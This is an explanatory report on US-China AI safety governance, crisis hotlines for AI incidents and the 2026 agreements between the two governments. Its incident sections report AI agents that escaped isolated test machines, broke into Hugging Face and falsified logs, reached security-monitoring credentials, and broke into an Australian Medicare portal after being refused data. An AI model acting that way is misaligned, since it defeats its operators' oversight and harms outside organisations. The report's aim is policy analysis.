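# China's place in international AI safety governance and in crisis hotlines for AI incidents

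## What would it mean to include China in AI safety governance?

AI safety governance is the set of laws, agreements, institutions and working practices through which governments and companies try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of it is national. The United States and China build most of the leading AI systems, but each regulates its own companies, and they share few arrangements for risks that spread from one country to the other. Including China could mean anything from holding regular meetings to allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. People who argue for or against "cooperating with China on AI" often have different arrangements in mind.

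### The technology, and why harm from it crosses borders

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program, answer questions and analyse data. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever has them can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

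Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. Researchers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros) to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Over the internet, an agent in one country can reach computers in another. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither case involved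 China, but an agent could reach a Chinese server in the same way. The most serious form of such an incident is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it.

Model weights also cross borders, and nobody can recall them once they are published. When a company publishes its weights ("open weights"), anyone can download the model, alter it and run it privately. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, warned in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. Many American firms host Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase, which run them on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), and the San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to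 $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax of Shanghai. A flaw in a Chinese model can therefore cause problems in the United States without anyone in China doing anything further.

### Where China stands in late 2026

Published estimates of how far China lags behind the United States range from about 3% to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

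China's lag in months is the time since the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 through December 2025, when the data end, came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026) estimated that in April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind. Epoch AI's newer comparison of open-weight and closed models shows a shorter average lag of four months since January 2026, but it sorts models by openness, not country, so it is only a rough guide to China's lag.

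Release dates also understate the US lead a little, because American labs often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to the lead to account for this, though that figure is the author's personal estimate.

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for March 2026, based on scores of 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so the percentage means little. If Arena points work like chess ratings, a lead of 39 points means voters prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low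 6%* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg Intelligence measure of the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, from the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

The measured gap between models also depends on which questions they face. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60% of the weight comes from questions that are private or have hidden answers, which developers cannot easily train for. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from a Chinese technology site. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, scored 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Moonshot had not yet published that model's weights, and the best model available to download scored 32.

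Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from later in the autumn, puts a newer Anthropic model at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, and suggests that the lag could reach nine months. It relies partly on Epoch AI's measurement of a six-to-seven-month gap for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. That figure covers only skill at hacking and related work, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in the same field in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

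Private tests deserve more weight than votes or public question sets, and their results fit the estimates of a lag in months better than the estimates of a gap of a few percent. The most defensible figure for late 2026 is that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months, perhaps somewhat more if one counts the models that American labs have not released. That is a short time for governance. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI to come from China about six months later.

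According to the same account, most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, but this may be becoming less common. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, and Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 only through its own service.

China is weakest in chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' Russian-language report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. IFP expects about 65% of the 2027 total to come from American-designed chips, including smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Other analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market, according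 to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Both forecasts can be right because sales inside China exclude what Chinese companies rent abroad.

Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says that the company's Ascend AI chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but that it cannot make enough for its customers there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*). Epoch AI estimates, as reported by ServerNews, that Huawei's entire 2026 output will amount to less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. No Chinese manufacturer can yet produce it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), and US export controls stop the main foreign makers from selling it to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States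 but lacks the chips and memory to turn it into compute, as Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

How Chinese models stay so close to American ones on so little hardware is disputed. ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation, training one model on a stronger one's outputs, closes about half of that gap. Beijing rejects the American charge that Chinese developers distil "aggressively and maliciously". Whatever the cause, training compute is a poor guide to ability. In Epoch AI's table, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scores within three points of the American Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the training compute, though Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative.

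### Who would act for each side

In Washington, the Treasury Department handles economic talks with Beijing, and the State Department handles broader diplomacy. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, supplies technical knowledge but does not regulate companies. In Beijing, Vice Premier He Lifeng oversees economic policy and negotiates trade with the Treasury secretary. The Foreign Ministry represents China in negotiations and at the United Nations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead AI regulator and can give orders to Chinese AI companies, so neither CAISI nor the CAC has an exact counterpart in the other government.

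Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. Track 1.5 mixes the two, usually with officials attending in a private capacity. Experts in Track 2 talks can try out ideas without committing anyone to them, but they can't make agreements on behalf of their governments.

### Four levels of cooperation

Proposals for working with China on AI safety fall into four levels. The later levels require each side to reveal more and rely more on the other's good faith.

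| Level | Example | What each side discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchanging views | The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 | Its opinion of the risks |
| 2. Reporting incidents | Notice that an agent has broken into computers in the other country | A failure, soon after it happens |
| 3. Sharing standards and tests | A joint test of a frontier model's hacking skills | Test questions, methods and access to models |
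| 4. Accepting limits that can be checked | A ceiling on the compute that goes into training | Data centres, chips and what companies do with them |

**Level 1** commits each government to little, because each chooses what to tell and neither has to act on what it hears. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University described this risk conversation to VOA as "the low-hanging fruit". Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, sees it as a possible confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the chance of misunderstanding without limiting weapons or technology, typically advance notice of a military exercise. He also suspects that the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship can bear at present.

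**Level 2** depends on domestic incident reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He would staff the channel with technical people. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. A government that reports such an event admits a failure on its own soil and may expose a weakness that the other could exploit. The government that receives the report has to decide whether the event was really an accident. Triolo therefore thinks that how long a channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

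Allies already practise **level 3**, and a Chinese model has been the subject of one test. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They asked it to write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

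For the comparison, the two institutes ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards off to measure their full capabilities. Doing the same with Beijing would mean giving a rival that kind of access, or at least the test materials. Test questions lose their value once a developer trains on them, and a good test of hacking skill also reveals something about how to hack. Common standards, such as an agreed definition of a dangerous capability, would be less risky to share than the tests themselves.

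**Level 4** calls for verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under a joint ceiling on training compute, for example, each side would have to let the other see where its large data centres are, how many chips they hold and, in some form, what runs on them. These are commercial secrets and, where armed forces use the same machines, military ones. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably limit compute at its own labs alone without losing its lead and without necessarily needing a deal with China.

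Cheating also hurts the honest party more at this level than at any other, because it has slowed its companies while its rival kept going. If the honest party led by six to eight months, a breach that stayed hidden for most of a year could put the cheater ahead. Some in Washington would therefore like a longer lead before they accept any slowdown. When Qian asked people there how long it would have to be, nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

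## How could an AI incident cause a crisis between the United States and China?

An AI incident could cause a crisis between the United States and China in two ways. An AI agent run by a company in one country might accidentally break into computers in the other, whose government might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack and retaliate. An AI system might also give false information to the government using it, leading that government's forces to act against the other country over something that never happened. Both kinds of failure occurred in 2026, though the known break-ins did not involve China.

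### The attribution problem

When someone breaks into a computer network, the victim has to find out which machines the intrusion came from, who controlled them and who gave the order. Security specialists call this attribution. It is slow even when the intruders are human, because they usually work through other people's machines and accounts.

An AI agent may break into a computer system without anyone having ordered it to. While trying to finish a harmless task, it can steal passwords and cover its tracks much as a spy agency's hackers would. Traces on the victim's computers can show what the agent did, but the evidence of what its operator wanted is in the operator's own records: the task the agent received, the limits on it, and when staff noticed something wrong. If the operator is a company in a rival country, the victim cannot get those records and has little reason to trust a summary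 of them.

The records may also be less reliable than they look. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

A victim can look for clues in the intruder's behaviour. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, noticed that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and ignoring anything a criminal could sell, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal. That made ordinary theft less likely, but it could not rule out a foreign intelligence service, which might want the same datasets.

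The victim of an intrusion can disconnect a server or cancel stolen passwords without knowing who is behind it or why, but decisions about retaliation, public accusations and military alerts depend on the answers. The danger is greatest when disconnecting isn't enough, for example because the intruder has reached the power grid or the systems that control nuclear weapons. Waiting for proof is then also risky, and a government may feel that it has to act on a guess. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

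### Three cases from 2026

**The Hugging Face breach.** In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off certain safeguards and run the models on computers it meant to isolate from the internet. The models escaped to the internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. They looked for material that would help them with the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over the whole attack, most of which achieved nothing. It stopped the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model.

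On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware that the agents were its own. On 19 July OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity inside the company. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and only then realised that they were dealing with the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Nine days had passed from the start of the break-in before anyone could have told Hugging Face that it was an accident.

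OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents reach the internet in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the hacking tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them. The company therefore had much of the relevant information before incident responders understood it. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face was also still correcting its published account of outside parties' role on 30 July, two weeks after its first notice.

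An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after it was refused data that was not public. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

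OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in on 19 September.

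OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia is a close US ally, and nobody there had cause to suspect an American attack, but a Chinese ministry that found the same traces in its own systems would have had more reason to suspect one.

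In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, an analyst at a US special operations command in Hawaii gave a chatbot a mix of intercepted communications and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew the wrong conclusion. The analyst missed the mistake and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report, which looked like any other when it reached commanders. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, aircraft were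 in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials took a closer look and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

That is one anonymous person's judgment, and a boarding would more likely have caused a serious diplomatic dispute. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The sources described similar errors elsewhere in US intelligence and knew of no common standard for catching them.

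*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, suggests that the ship case led the two governments to agree on an AI incident channel. It bases this on the timing, since CNN published on 18 September, senior officials met in New York on 20 September, and Beijing announced the results on 26 September. The commentary acknowledges that neither government has connected the two, and reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked about the ship by journalists, claimed to know nothing about it. The timing is weak evidence, because officials seldom arrange a meeting of that rank in two days. American officials could have had the case in mind since the spring, but nobody has shown that they did. Ruhl (2024) had also already proposed such a channel in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

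### How much a message can change: a worked illustration

Suppose an AI agent from one country has broken into an important network in the other, and the victim's government thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. It waits to see whether the other government sends a message saying it was an accident. Suppose governments send this message after 90% of accidents and, falsely, after 30% of attacks. All figures in this illustration are invented. Out of 100 such incidents, the victim could expect the following.

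| What really happened | Message arrives | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Deliberate attack | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The message arrives in 60 cases, of which 15 are attacks, so a victim who receives it should put the chance of an attack at 15/60, or 25%. Silence follows in 40 cases, of which 35 are attacks, so a victim who hears nothing should put the chance at 35/40, or 87.5%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence:

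P(attack | message) = P(attack) × P(message | attack) ÷ P(message) = 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.25

The message is useful only because honest governments send it more often than attackers do. If attackers also sent it 90% of the time, it would arrive in 45 of 50 accidents and 45 of 50 attacks, and the victim would be back to a 50% chance of either, whether or not the message arrived. A hotline over which both sides always deny everything can't help them tell accidents from attacks, however quickly someone answers it.

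A government can make its message more convincing by including information an attacker would want to keep secret. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the weakness its agent had used and offered supporting evidence. A spy agency that disclosed such a weakness would lose that way into the system. If honest governments sent such a message after 90% of accidents and attackers sent one after only 5% of attacks, receiving it would lower the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to about 5%.

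The effect also depends on the victim's starting estimate. If the victim initially puts the chance of an attack at 20%, the ordinary message lowers it to about 8%, while silence raises it to about 64%. In a military stand-off, the victim might start at 80%. The same message would lower that only to 57%, so the victim would still think an attack more likely than not.

Recent incidents give governments some reason to start with a lower estimate of the chance that a break-in was deliberate. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during tests. According to the Huxiu commentary, the CLTR, a British research centre, had counted 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by 9 August 2026, including 306 in July. But most did no real damage, and many involved behaviour such as an agent faking a user's approval, so the count is a poor guide to how often a break-in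 at a power station would be accidental.

### Silence from a government that does not know

The illustration so far assumes that a government knows when one of its companies has had an accident, but the company itself may not know. In July, OpenAI did not know about its accident for nine days. In the Medicare case, it may not have known for almost eight weeks, and it then took another four weeks to notify Australia. If the victim in either case had been a Chinese agency, Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing while OpenAI was still unaware of the accident.

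If companies inform their governments in time in only one accident out of five, the government knows about ten of the 50 accidents. The message arrives in nine of those ten (90%), and silence follows the other 41 accidents. Attacks still produce 15 messages and 35 silences, because a government that has ordered an attack always knows about it. The chance that an incident followed by silence was an attack is now 35/76, or 46%, slightly less than the victim's starting estimate of 50%.

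A victim who didn't realise how little the other government knew would still infer 87.5% from the silence, almost twice the correct figure. That error could lead it to retaliate instead of waiting. Beijing might easily make this mistake, because Chinese officials are used to the CAC's power over Chinese AI companies and could assume that Washington watches American companies just as closely.

The message also stops being reassuring. It arrives in 24 cases, of which 15 are attacks, so the chance of an attack after a message is 62.5%, higher than before it came. A prompt denial looks suspicious when innocent governments usually know too little to send one. This result depends on the invented figures, but a real attacker can prepare its story in advance, while an innocent government has to wait for a company to investigate. If companies reported incidents promptly to their own government, it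 would help both sides interpret each other's messages and silences correctly.

### Which incidents a call could help with

In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. Theft and crime need to be considered separately, because someone intends harm but neither government does.

| Type | Hypothetical example | What a call could achieve |
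|---|---|---|
| Accident | A company's agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computers during a test | A great deal: the caller can explain what happened and stop the agent |
| Theft by a third party | Thieves copy a frontier model's weights and use the model abroad | A warning, if it comes before the thieves strike |
| Criminal misuse | A gang uses a freely available model to extort money from banks | Help from police and network operators in the other country |
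| Deliberate state attack | An intelligence service sends agents into an electricity grid | Little about guilt, but it can carry demands and warnings |

**Accidents** are the incidents best suited to a hotline call, because both governments want the damage to stop and the caller usually gains from telling the truth. Ruhl imagines a US military drone that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. American officers would want their Chinese counterparts to know immediately that nobody had ordered its movements. He also describes a powerful AI system at a laboratory in a third country that starts accumulating money on stock markets and tries to enter critical infrastructure. Neither the United States nor China would be to blame, and they might have only minutes to compare what they knew.

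The cargo ship was a different kind of accident, and a call before any boarding would have helped less. American officers could have asked Beijing what was on board, but that would have revealed what they were watching and given the crew time to hide anything illicit. Beijing would have denied the charge whether or not it was true, so its answer would have carried no information, as in that case in the illustration. Closer checking inside the US military was the better safeguard, and it worked, though late. If troops had boarded the ship, a call could still have helped to explain the mistake before China responded.

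**Theft** of an AI model is awkward to report, because a government may have to admit the security failure before it knows who the thief is. But the warning is more useful if it comes early. If the government reports the theft only after the stolen model has shut down a port, for example, the report sounds much more like an excuse than it would have the week before.

**Criminal misuse** could lead the victim to blame the wrong country, since a model's origin is not evidence of who is using it. A gang anywhere could attack an American bank with a Chinese open-weight model. Either government could call the other to ask it to shut down servers or preserve evidence on its territory. Police and cybersecurity agencies could handle most such requests without involving senior officials, unless the damage was so great that people blamed the other state.

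After a deliberate attack, a call has a narrower purpose. The victim should expect that the attacker may deny everything. But the victim can still demand that the attack stop and say what it will do if it doesn't, and the attacker can try to convince the victim that spying is not preparation for war. Sisson thinks both countries' leaders should quickly be told of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, whatever its cause.

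### Are existing contacts enough?

Sceptics can argue that none of this calls for a new channel. The two governments already have embassies, a leaders' hotline dating from 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries, set up in 2008. Ruhl writes that US officers reportedly used the military line in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared a surprise attack. Security teams already contact one another across borders without going through diplomats, and OpenAI and Hugging Face found the cause of their incident this way. A hotline would not have stopped the cargo ship operation any sooner than the officials who reread the report did. Beijing has also left American calls unanswered in past crises, and a new hotline would not make officials more willing to answer.

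The sceptics are right that existing hotlines could carry the calls, and Ruhl himself allows that the two governments could agree to discuss AI incidents over them. Their argument is weaker on who would be talking and what they would know. The military line connects defence ministries, but the people who know the facts about a runaway agent would probably be a private company's engineers. In the Medicare case, the message went through ordinary cybersecurity contacts to a public inbox and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. American and Chinese officials would have to do better with far less goodwill between them. Agreeing in advance on who calls whom, and what they must be ready to explain, would save time even without a new line.

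In the Australian case, however, a channel between governments could have shortened only the last nine of the 92 days between the break-in and the call to the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done, and another 29 passed before it told anyone in Australia.

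## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had publicly agreed on three things about AI: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments should hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but the Chinese account of their meeting is reportedly more general. Neither government has published rules for carrying out any of this.

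Most of the record consists of readouts, which are governments' own summaries of their meetings. Each side chooses what to include, so a commitment is firmer if it appears in both readouts than if it appears in only one. A remark in a television interview is weaker evidence than a single readout.

### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

President Joe Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. China also listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. Neither side said what the talks should achieve.

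The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. According to the two sides' separate accounts, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

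Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts of the meeting. The two presidents also agreed that their countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly, but that commitment is too general to rule anything out.

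The nuclear commitment is clear because it is narrow. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is made at the top of government and which neither country was publicly planning to give to a machine. It doesn't cover AI systems that detect an incoming attack or recommend a response. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported approaching missiles, the order would still be consistent with the commitment, because a human made the decision.

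### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first trip to China by a US president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May reported that he and Xi had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials later presented the AI dialogue as part of that relationship.

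There is little sign that the May summit produced a specific commitment on AI. The American list of results from September, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appears to reprint, traces two new boards for trade and investment to that summit, but not the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry also dates the dialogue's first session to September.

Some academics saw more significance in the meeting. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published an analysis crediting it with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, one contributor argued that China had a real incentive to support a protocol of "best practices" on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication, but also expected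 Beijing to speed up the deployment of AI agents. These were interpretations of what might follow, and the part about crisis communication proved fairly accurate in September.

### How AI entered the trade talks

AI returned to the official agenda in September through trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng's team met Bessent's team in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. On 24 September, before Trump and Xi met at the White House, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced that the teams had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

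Four days later, the ministry added that He and Bessent would establish the dialogue themselves as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had focused on the incident channel in the pre-summit meetings.

The Geneva talks had no regular forum to return to, whereas the trade teams held their eighth round in September, and the head of each team has direct access to their president. But the AI dialogue now depends on the trade relationship and could stop if the trade talks broke down. In September the two governments extended a trade truce, due to expire on 10 November, by only two months, according to *中美启动“超级智能”对话*, a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper.

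### The September texts side by side

The White House released its fact sheet on Xi's state visit late on 25 September. The Chinese government released a list of eight points on 26 September, which the state broadcaster CCTV published as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The seventh point is about AI.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
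| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |
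| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" | No mention |

The two governments' texts match almost word for word on substance, which is good evidence that their officials negotiated the wording together. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the English version from China's state news agency, also agrees with the Chinese list.

The difference over whether the dialogue already existed matters little, because its first session had taken place days earlier. Both governments called the November meeting the "next" one. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as inaugural, which conflicts with both texts and with the Chinese commerce ministry. The American "by November" makes most sense as the end of November, the deadline the ministry gave.

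The two governments disagree more visibly about what to call AI. Trump announced at the United Nations on 22 September that US government documents would switch to "super intelligence". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound "fake". On 29 September he signed an executive order making the change, according to another White House fact sheet.

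Beijing did not adopt the new American term. *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, quotes a Chinese spokesperson as saying that China respected the American side's choice of wording and that everyone could go on discussing the matter as the technology developed. The Chinese list and Xinhua's English report both kept "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text therefore does not support the American claim that the two leaders agreed on the new term.

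The name could affect what the channel covers. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would exclude every accident that has happened so far. Trump's order only replaces the old term with the new one, so US officials probably mean the same technology as their Chinese counterparts. But the fact sheet applies the new term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without specifying them.

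The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This item does not appear in the American list as Tulsa Today printed it. The Chinese government listed the memorandum separately from the AI channel and did not mention AI in that item. An accident involving a military AI system might therefore fall under the memorandum, the AI channel, both or neither.

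### What the two governments left undefined

Neither government has explained what counts as an "incident". The English word and its Chinese counterpart, 事件, can both refer to an accident or a deliberate act. An AI agent breaking into a foreign network would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether the term covers the theft of model weights or a false intelligence report like the one that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring.

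The United States and China have also not agreed how serious an incident must be to mention, so each side will decide for itself. Berkowitz noted at the time that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. An analyst at the research firm Counterpoint told AFP, in comments reported by Lianhe Zaobao, that deciding which events to report would be the hard part because attribution is often slow.

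Neither country has named a contact for urgent messages. Bessent and He run the dialogue, but neither text assigns them or their ministries to answer such messages. An American official with news of a runaway AI agent could not tell from either document whether to call the Chinese commerce ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the CAC or the armed forces.

The September texts set a date for the dialogue but no deadline for opening the channel or reporting an incident. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. If the United States took that long to tell China about a similar break-in, it would still be complying with the texts. It could also say nothing, because the two governments agreed to establish a channel but did not promise to use it.

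One defence of this vagueness is that leaders usually settle the principle and leave the details to officials, who had only a few days in September. A short text may also have been the only one that both sides would accept. But the two sides' interests start to differ over the definitions. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent has suggested the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Neither text mentions these dangers.

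The leaders also described the talks differently. In the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Beijing also reported that Trump supported continued dialogue and closer cooperation, according to Lianhe Zaobao. But Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject, Al Bayan reported.

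At a Foreign Ministry briefing on 28 September, a journalist asked whether the new arrangement was closer to the American preference for narrow warning systems than to China's preference for broad international rules. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not dispute the premise. He said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

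### Shenzhen and the military pledge

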